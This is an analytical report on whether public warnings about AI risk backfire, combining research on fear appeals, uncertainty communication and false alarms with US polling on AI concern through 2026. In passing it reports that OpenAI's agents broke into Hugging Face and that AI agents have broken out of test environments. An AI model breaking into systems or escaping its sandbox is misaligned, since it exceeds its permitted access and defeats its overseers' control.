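A correlation between worry about AI and distrust of technology companies does not show that warnings about AI make people worried or reduce their trust. The same correlation would appear if people who already distrusted the companies were quicker to believe that AI is dangerous, or if something else, such as losing a job, caused both the worry and the distrust.

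Bullock and colleagues asked how often people came across AI systems and stories about AI, but not whether they had heard any warnings. Those with more exposure trusted AI companies more (a correlation of 0.41) and saw slightly less risk (−0.11). We would expect the opposite if coverage of AI were steadily reducing trust in companies. But the measure combines using AI with reading about it, and people who like AI probably do more of both.

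The same problem remains with more elaborate statistics. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023 to build a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which answers help to predict others. Support for legal requirements on AI was strongly associated with whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate and with which parties they favoured. The arrows do not establish what causes what, because their directions partly reflect the researchers' assumptions. The researchers had ruled out some arrows in advance, including any from views about AI to political preference.

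An experiment can test the effect of a warning directly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* is a 2026 survey experiment that records people's attitudes before and after they read a packet of articles. One of the packets describes severe, large-scale dangers from AI. Even in an experiment like this, a campaigner might count a fall in trust in AI companies as a success. Trust in a company is also trust in the messenger only when the company's own leader gives the warning.

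## What do health, weather and vaccine warnings show about fear, uncertainty and false alarms?

Health officials and weather forecasters warn the public far more often than AI campaigners do, and they often learn soon afterward whether people listened and whether the danger came. Researchers have used records of these warnings, along with hundreds of experiments, to study whether fear gets people to act, whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in the speaker, and whether people stop listening after a false alarm. Studies of AI messages have barely examined these questions.

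### Fear, and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing a threat. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what they recommended. If answers follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who saw a fear appeal would be more favourable to the recommendation than the average person in the comparison group.

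Results varied greatly between samples, and some frightening messages did worse than the comparison. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear reliably backfired, though it worked better for some types than others.

| Type of message | Average effect, in standard deviations | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Tells people they can act, or that acting will help | 0.43 | 92 |
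| Does not tell them this | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses that the harm is severe and that the reader is at risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses only that the harm is severe | 0.23 | 125 |

The first row concerns efficacy, which has two parts. Self-efficacy is people's belief that they can do what the message recommends, and response efficacy is their belief that doing it will work. Several theories of fear appeals hold that frightened people judge whether the recommended action would protect them. If they think it would, they have a reason to act. Otherwise they may try to reduce their fear by avoiding the message or deciding that it exaggerates. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages without any assurance of efficacy still worked, though only about half as well as messages with it. Some theorists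 had expected them to backfire.

Highly frightening messages showed no clear advantage over moderately frightening ones. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, the difference was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to +0.24, so a real difference in either direction is still possible.

By this account, an extinction message conveys a severe threat but very little response efficacy, because readers know how to sign a petition but may doubt that it would work. That would fit its last place in the British and American message tests, though neither test varied whether the message offered a remedy. Adding a remedy, such as a particular bill with the date of the vote, would probably help more than making the danger sound worse.

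Some of the advantage of efficacy may not carry over to AI. About four fifths of the samples concerned health, where people can often protect themselves. A tetanus jab protects the person who has it whatever other people do, but a letter to a legislator only helps if enough other people write too. The 13 samples on the environment or society had an average effect of 0.24, but the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45. Health campaigns also tend to warn about dangers the audience already accepts as real, such as cancer.

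There is less evidence on how fear appeals affect behaviour than on how they affect attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear usually improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. It showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many were vaccinated. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an unintended effect of fear. In an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, pictures of sick children, meant to show the danger of going unvaccinated, increased the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

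Researchers still disagree about whether campaigns should use fear. As *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* explains, opponents argue that it makes people defensive and works only in rare cases. A 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok was also much less favourable to fear appeals than the later one by Tannenbaum and colleagues. For AI campaigners, the two sides' practical advice overlaps because both expect fear to work best when people believe they can do something about the threat.

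### A gloomy message in 63 countries

A much larger experiment on climate change found that the same message could increase one kind of action and reduce another. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a passage from a literary text. One of the eleven presented gloomy information about climate change to provoke negative emotions.

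Participants then said whether they would share a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy. They could also do a dull task to have real trees planted, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page funded one tree, up to eight.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, the most of any of the eleven messages, but it also appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. None of the messages increased tree planting in the main analysis, and three others also seemed to reduce it.

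Fatigue may explain part of the drop. The messages and exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so participants may have wanted to finish the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for completion time, five of the eleven increased planting, but some of the negative effects remained. Someone who sees a gloomy message on a phone won't have just spent several minutes on a questionnaire, so the drop might be smaller outside the experiment.

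The message also seems to have lowered support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, up to 65 on a 100-point scale. They were a minority, since average belief was about 86. By contrast, in the three-country experiment on blaming extreme weather on climate change, doubters moved towards the message more than believers did. That experiment's messages relied much less on emotion. Gloomy messages may work less well on doubters than plain causal claims, but no one has compared the two directly.

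A campaign that judged its messages by how often people shared them would choose the gloomy one, which might bring few people to meetings. Signing an online petition takes seconds, so gloom may affect it more as it affects sharing than as it affects tree planting. That is a guess, because the study included no petition and nothing about AI. People have also had much longer to form firm views on climate change than on AI, so an AI message may reach fewer committed doubters.

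Untested approaches can fail even when they sound practical. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports another tournament of this kind, in which giving people feedback on their own carbon footprints did not change their behaviour, although large environmental agencies promote such feedback.

### Admitting uncertainty

Campaigners may worry that admitting how little anyone knows will make them sound weak, but whether it does seems to depend on how they say it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat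 higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with the sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or in the writers. The vague sentence reduced both, but trust in the number fell much more. When van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. The range did slightly lower trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations.

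They also ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain, but did not detectably change trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with 10,519 people. It likewise found that a range might slightly lower trust in a COVID-19 statistic but did not affect trust in its source.

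Stating uncertainty did not produce a statistically significant increase in trust in any of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In some older studies described in the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), giving a range made the speaker seem honest and competent to between 25% and 49% of participants, but dishonest and incompetent to between 8% and 20%.

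"A 10% chance of catastrophe" is clearer than "AI might destroy us", because people interpret words like "might" and "likely" very differently. But these experiments don't establish that AI campaigners should use the number. They tested uncertainty about facts that someone could in principle have counted, such as how many people had no job last spring, and Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may react worse to uncertainty about the future. Their sources were also official reports and statisticians, whom readers had little reason to suspect of exaggerating.

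The range for AI is also much wider, and it comes from disagreement. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the rest gave a lower one. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, cite earlier research in which people reacted worst to uncertainty caused by expert disagreement and better to uncertainty caused by limits in the data. A campaigner who says "10%" without mentioning the disagreement may therefore sound more credible at first, but would struggle when an opponent brings it up.

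### Admitting drawbacks

Speakers can also be open about facts that weaken their case. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested this with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine, such as that its side effects were "acceptable". Others read specific information that was either favourable or unfavourable (for example, that the vaccine was less safe or less effective than a flu jab).

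The unfavourable details made people less willing to have the vaccine, but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Petersen explains in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that people who get vague answers suspect they are being misled. He argues that hesitation based on real drawbacks is easier to deal with, because the authorities can still explain why the vaccine is worth having.

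An AI campaigner could do the equivalent by saying that nobody knows how many suicides chatbots have contributed to, or that AI has also helped many people. If Petersen and colleagues' finding carries over, readers might become slightly less alarmed but trust the campaigner more. A group that wants people to read its next warning could reasonably accept that trade, but one with a single chance to win a vote next week might not.

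Findings about health authorities may not apply to AI-risk campaigners. During the pandemic, health authorities wanted to calm people, so listeners did not expect them to admit side effects. Campaigners want to raise the alarm, so the equivalent admission for them is that a danger may be smaller than people fear. Both admissions work against the speaker's aim, but nobody seems to have tested whether they increase trust equally when the speaker is a campaigner, whom people do not rely on for official advice.

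In a related trial from April 2021, described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, UK adults read either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines or a balanced account of the evidence. Readers found the balanced version at least as trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more so. A second study, on nuclear power, had similar results. The Communication Initiative quotes the researchers' conclusion that people who write for maximum influence "may lose some of their audience's trust". Readers who already disagree are the most likely to turn away, so testing messages on a campaign's own supporters would be a poor way to detect the loss.

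Candour about uncertainty can also mislead when it gives doubts more weight than the evidence does. LISAvienna reports an online study in which 2,989 American adults saw a vaccine message from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that contradicted the scientific consensus. Those who read it thought side effects more likely and were less inclined to get vaccinated. The University of Copenhagen (2026), apparently describing the same study, adds that a text stressing uncertainty lowered trust in the health authority. The research therefore doesn't support sounding doubtful about everything. A campaigner can state firmly that data centres pushed up the cost of one power auction and then say that the risk of extinction is a matter of judgement.

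### What if the forecast is wrong?

Speakers who admit uncertainty may benefit later if events differ from their estimate. Stedtnitz and colleagues tested this with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Participants read estimates of how safe or effective a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine was, some with a range and some without. They then read new data showing the vaccine was worse than estimated but still just within the range.

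The range did little to reduce confidence in the vaccine at the start, and people who had seen it lost less confidence after the bad news than people who had seen only the single figure. However, the questions were about the vaccine, not about whoever had made the forecast. The outcome was also worse than people had expected, whereas in a false alarm it is better. We can't be sure that listeners would be as forgiving when a campaigner predicts a disaster that doesn't happen, even if the campaigner had said it might not.

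Tornado warnings provide better evidence on false alarms, because there are thousands of them and about three quarters are false. A warning can be worth following even if it is probably false. If going down to the basement is one hundredth as bad for a family as being caught upstairs in a tornado, they should go whenever the chance of a tornado is above 1%. Forecasters who warned only when the chance was 25% would still be wrong three times out of four.

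In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, after accounting for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit. Most tornadoes kill nobody, so even a large percentage increase in deaths is a small increase in the average number killed per tornado. Areas may also differ in ways the analysis did not account for.

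Surveys have been less consistent. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people were less likely to take protective action in counties with more false alarms. But the actual rate did not predict what residents thought the rate was, and residents disagreed about what counted as a false alarm. If people don't know how often forecasters are wrong, a considered loss of trust seems unlikely to explain their behaviour. In four later surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no relationship between a county's false-alarm rate and protective action.

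A laboratory experiment allows a cleaner test because researchers can set the rate of false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. A computer program advised them, and its rate of false alarms differed between groups. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice. This agrees with the experiments on numerical ranges and extends the finding to numbers about the future.

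On this evidence, one mistaken warning is unlikely to ruin a campaign, though a long run of them might. It is hard to say how long a run, because warnings about AI differ from tornado warnings in several ways. Tornado warnings come from one official service, concern a particular place and expire within the hour. Warnings about AI come from professors, executives and activists, who contradict each other. A listener who remembers that "the experts" got something wrong may blame people who never said it. Sheltering from a tornado also takes only half an hour, whereas halting AI development would be far more disruptive. The public may tolerate fewer false alarms when acting on them is more disruptive.

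### The deepfakes of 2024

The public has already been able to check one prominent warning about AI. Many commentators predicted that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) would flood the national elections held in more than 60 countries in 2024. That January, the experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and the report linked the danger to AI and the coming elections.

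The warnings soon seemed to come true. Days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to stay home. The political consultant behind it later said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

Reviews at the end of 2024 found no flood of AI-generated election misinformation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that December that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers had identified on its platforms around major elections. Meta had an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers can't count fakes they don't notice. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported that half of the cases, which the magazine *Wired* had collected, involved no intent to deceive. They argued that people could have made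 the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US election, but cautioned that researchers had too little data to be sure. It also found that such content had inflamed political debate.

How badly the warnings about election deepfakes failed depends on what people had predicted. Campaigns and pranksters did use deepfakes, as some had said they would. Others expected the fakes to dominate the elections, which did not happen as far as anyone can tell, and the claim that they would change a national result remains unsupported. People who predicted only that deepfakes would be used, but worded their warnings as if the fakes would dominate, were easy to criticize.

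The warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted. In February 2024, US regulators banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls, and 20 technology companies promised to act against deceptive election content. OpenAI later said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But anyone determined to make a fake could use other tools, so these precautions probably don't explain all of the shortfall. Their possible effect still makes it harder to tell whether the warnings were false alarms than it is with tornado warnings, which can't prevent a tornado.

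Nobody appears to have measured how the episode affected trust in those who gave the warnings. That would have required surveying the same people before and after the elections about their trust in named researchers, journalists or campaign groups. Polls at the time asked about concern instead. In a Pew Research Center survey shortly before the US election, 57% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about the use of AI to spread false information about the candidates. A later fall in that figure would not show that people had lost trust in the messengers. Many people may not know that the predicted surge in AI-generated false information didn't happen, just as residents of tornado counties don't know how many of their warnings were false.

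### Forecasts that are hard to score

Extinction forecasts are much harder to check than the predictions about 2024. A campaigner who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next decade also gives a 90% chance that it won't happen, so a safe decade is only weak evidence against the forecast. If a listener initially thinks this campaigner and a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1% are equally likely to be right, ten safe years should lower the listener's confidence in the campaigner only from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.999), or about 47%. If the campaigner had said 90%, it would fall to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.999), or about 9%.

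The campaigner can't improve their record in the same way, because nobody would be left to credit a correct forecast of extinction. Listeners may also judge forecasts more harshly than the probabilities justify. The website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance of winning the 2016 US election, and many people called its forecast wrong when he won.

Dated forecasts of smaller events can earn a speaker trust or lose it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years. Hospitals were still short of radiologists long after that deadline, and he later said that he had spoken too broadly. Critics of AI warnings often bring up the remark, which would be harder to do if he hadn't given a date. Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs also has a date, but he said that AI "could"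 eliminate half of them within five years, which would strictly be true even if it eliminated none.

Forecasters can keep an honest record by giving a probability as well as a date and calculating a Brier score. The score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.81 and a 20% forecast scores 0.04. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages well below that over many questions has shown some skill.

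A campaign group could publish twenty such forecasts a year, for example on whether AI agents will break out of another test environment or whether prices will rise in a particular region's power auction. The scores would not prove that the group was right about extinction, because skill at predicting the next year may not extend to the next fifty. But listeners could judge the group by its scores as well as its confidence, and a reporter could check them.

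## Has campaigning about AI risk produced a backlash?

Since 2023, Americans have heard many warnings about AI from scientists, campaigners and company heads. They have also tried chatbots, argued over data centres near their homes and read about layoffs. Polls measure the combined effect of all this, so they can't show how much of any change came from campaigners. But they can show whether worry about AI has fallen, as it should have if the warnings had led many people to the opposite view.

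### Worry about AI has not fallen

The most useful polling series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for all adults. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) splits them by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

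| Year | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, Democrats | More concerned, Republicans | More excited, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 31% | 45% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 46% | 55% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% | 9% |

Concern jumped by 14 percentage points between 2022 and 2023 and has been flat since. We can't tell from the jump whether the warnings worked, because in the months between those two surveys millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, and leading scientists signed both a letter calling for a pause and the extinction statement. The 2021 figure also isn't strictly comparable with the latest one. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that Pew's 2021 question began with a short definition and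 referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs".

Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The older group still believed in the harm, since slightly more of them said in 2026 than in 2024 that AI would reduce the number of jobs. Among the under-30s, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Young workers are also the ones whose employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, so their own prospects may have worried them more than any campaign did. But campaigners also talk about jobs, and the poll can't separate the two influences.

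Other pollsters get similar results. Roser compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. He left out polls of people who sign up to take surveys online, because those polls can have huge errors. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

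In March 2026, 55% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University telephone poll said that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that this was 11 points more than in April 2025. Pew's figure rose by only 2 points between 2025 and 2026. This may be because Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose in 2026, and people can become more worried and still choose it.

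When pollsters ask what is wrong with AI, people mention things they can see or expect to see soon. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News survey in which 63% of voters said that AI hurt privacy and 13% that it helped. For job creation, 56% said that it hurt and 21% that it helped. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Companies are responsible for the data centres and the noise, although campaigners may have influenced what people believe about the water use.

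This evidence doesn't prove that warnings never backfire. Warnings could have made some people less worried while products and layoffs made others more worried, leaving overall concern flat. Only experiments with a comparison group can rule that out. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines made AI seem more dangerous.

### How many people fear extinction?

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about this without expecting it to happen, and polls that ask about likelihood or priorities get much lower numbers.

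| Question | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is one of my two most important issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |

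The last two figures come from a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their top two issues. The title's "don't care" may be unfair, because someone who thinks extinction likely but sees no way to prevent it might instead name an issue that a politician could do something about, such as the cost of living.

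YouGov, which surveys members of an online panel, has the longest record of answers to the same question about AI and extinction. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In its November 2023 survey, the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a smaller poll with much the same wording, in which 36% were concerned in late 2024. Concern may therefore have dipped after the first wave of warnings, but it later rose among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the figure for conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

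These figures don't support the claim, linked to the Seismic Foundation, that concern about losing control of AI has halved. The drop from 46% to 36% is about a fifth, and part of it may be due to a change of pollster or sample. Comparing questions that don't match could easily produce an apparent halving, as the gap between 73% and 27% in the table shows. Seismic's 2025 poll placed existential risk last among the public's concerns about AI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. But that ranking doesn't show whether concern rose or fell, because existential risk could stay last even if concern about every risk grew.

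Fear of extinction doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity with AI. In an earlier YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users may be reacting to what the tools can do, or they may read more about AI, including warnings.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

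In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post warning of extinction drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

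Coxon had given up his job, so his warning was harder to dismiss as advertising than one from a chief executive. Hubinger still had his, and many people took his post as either a blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before the company was due to go public. Axios also noted that inside an AI company, a figure like 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while the public hears it as an alarm because most people would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

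If a blunt extinction warning made people reverse their beliefs, polls taken in the following weeks might show it. Between 13 and 15 September, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans polled from 16 to 18 September wanted to slow development but not stop it. At the end of the month, 86% of Quinnipiac University's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

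These results show no sign that the public has turned against the warning, but they don't show that Coxon persuaded anyone either. Concern was already widespread before he resigned. The best available comparison is Quinnipiac's question about AI's effect on daily life, which it asked in both March and September. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, a smaller change than the March poll's margin of error of 3.3 points. Coxon's warning was about human survival, so it could have made people more or less worried about that without changing their answers about daily life.

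Even a clear rise in fear of extinction would be hard to attribute to Coxon's post. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for a slowdown by the time the Politico survey began. A pollster could at least have compared people who saw the post with those who didn't by asking the same people about extinction in late August and again in mid-September. The post's 110 million views can't replace that comparison, because they include repeat views and views from outside the United States.

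The episode also says little about blaming many harms on AI. Coxon made one accusation, against companies he had worked for.

### Are Democrats and Republicans moving apart?

Overall concern in Pew's surveys has been flat since 2023, but it rose 10 points among Democrats and fell 10 points among Republicans. An average can hide a belief reversal in this way, so the Republican figures are worth examining more closely.

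Almost all of the fall in Republicans' concern was matched by a rise in the share who felt equally concerned and excited, from 31% to 40%, while the share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 9% to 10%. Pew Research Center also found that 68% of Republicans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, barely changed from 70% in 2024. Conservatives' concern about extinction has stayed level in YouGov's polls. The reversal therefore seems small, with Republicans less gloomy about AI overall but about as likely as before to believe in its main dangers.

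Democrats changed more, with the share expecting fewer jobs rising from 58% to 75% in two years. General concern changed most at the ideological extremes, rising 18 points among liberal Democrats since 2023 and falling 14 among conservative Republicans. Among moderates in both parties, concern hardly changed.

That pattern suggests people were following their own side's leaders. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and several AI executives have worked closely with his administration, which gives liberals a new reason to dislike the technology and conservatives a reason to give it a chance. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Republican concern had already fallen by 4 points in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Campaigners may have contributed if listeners came to associate their warnings with the left, though nobody has measured whether this happened.

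The apparent gap between the parties depends on the question. The Politico poll grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the results.

| Answer | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| There is a significant risk that it will | 17% | 26% |
| There is a moderate risk that it will | 27% | 29% |
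| Pause AI development | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 40% | 28% |

In the first three rows combined, 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. Harris voters favoured a pause by 30 points and Trump voters by only 4. The gap is wider still on questions about strong feelings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

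The partisan divide also depends on which harm a campaigner talks about. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were concerned about AI and jobs (da Costa, *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*). About two thirds of Democrats, up from half in 2025, were very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans. But around 60% of voters wanted limits on new data centres, whichever party they supported. Campaigning about carbon emissions is therefore more partisan than campaigning about the local power supply.

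All of this is mild compared with the partisan reactions to climate attribution. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon both headlined a forum in Washington in September as critics of the AI industry. Few Americans think either party is better at handling AI. In an NBC News survey from March 2026, which Smith (2026) reports in *Poll*, voters didn't think either was doing a good job. The issue isn't yet associated with one party, but Democrats' opinions have changed quickly enough that this could change.

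### Whom has the public stopped trusting?

Polls often find low trust in AI companies. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, including 45% who had none. Some of those leaders have warned about AI risk, but the poll doesn't show whether their warnings reduced trust. The question didn't mention the warnings, and people have other reasons for distrust, such as layoffs, data centres and the Hugging Face break-in.

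Trust in the companies now varies by party as well. The Washington Times (2026), citing an annual survey by Axios and Harris, reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024. By 2026, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. The newspaper's statement that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of the companies is hard to reconcile with that 35%.

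Trust in regulators seems to depend partly on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew ran the survey in February 2026, about a year after Trump returned to office. In the Los Angeles Times report, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. Because this loss of confidence in regulators followed a change of president, it is poor evidence about the effect of AI warnings.

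Trust in the people who warn about AI risk matters most for this question, and the figures above don't measure it. Pew has asked Americans for years about their confidence in scientists, but that question covers scientists in general rather than the AI researchers who sign statements about extinction. A fall in that confidence could have more to do with vaccines than with AI. A regular poll about particular campaign groups would be more useful, but it would need to let respondents say they had never heard of a group.

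The public may not know AI-safety groups well enough to have lost trust in them. Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for people making videos about AI safety, told Transformer that the public's response to the field is mostly "Who are you guys?" The groups' reputation may have suffered more among insiders. Many of the groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. A former Biden administration official said that people on the left in Washington regarded effective altruists as "the devil", while people in Silicon Valley saw them as left-wing.

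### The critics' case

The AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng made the complaint most relevant to single-cause attribution in his March 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026). He wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. His example was a large British study in which the extinction message failed and a message about environmental harm did much better. He predicted a flood of messages about the environment and warfare, and said that job losses and harm to children also move people to act.

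Ng accepts that all of these problems deserve serious attention. He objects to one-sided accounts, such as exaggerated claims about data centres and incorrect claims by employers that AI caused their layoffs. He warned that what happened to nuclear power could happen to AI. By his account, oil companies spread fear of nuclear energy for years, countries built fewer nuclear plants, and millions of people died early from air pollution from other power sources.

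Ng argues that warnings persuade too well. If he is right about nuclear power, the campaign against it won people over, which is the opposite of a belief reversal. But he does describe losing trust in the messengers himself. He says that when the "anti-AI coalition" makes an argument, he considers whether its position is consistent or whether it is promoting whatever concern will sway the public at the moment. Campaigners who changed their list of harms to follow the polls would fail that test. Ng already opposed these campaigns and works in the industry, so his reaction may not be typical of people with no stake in the matter.

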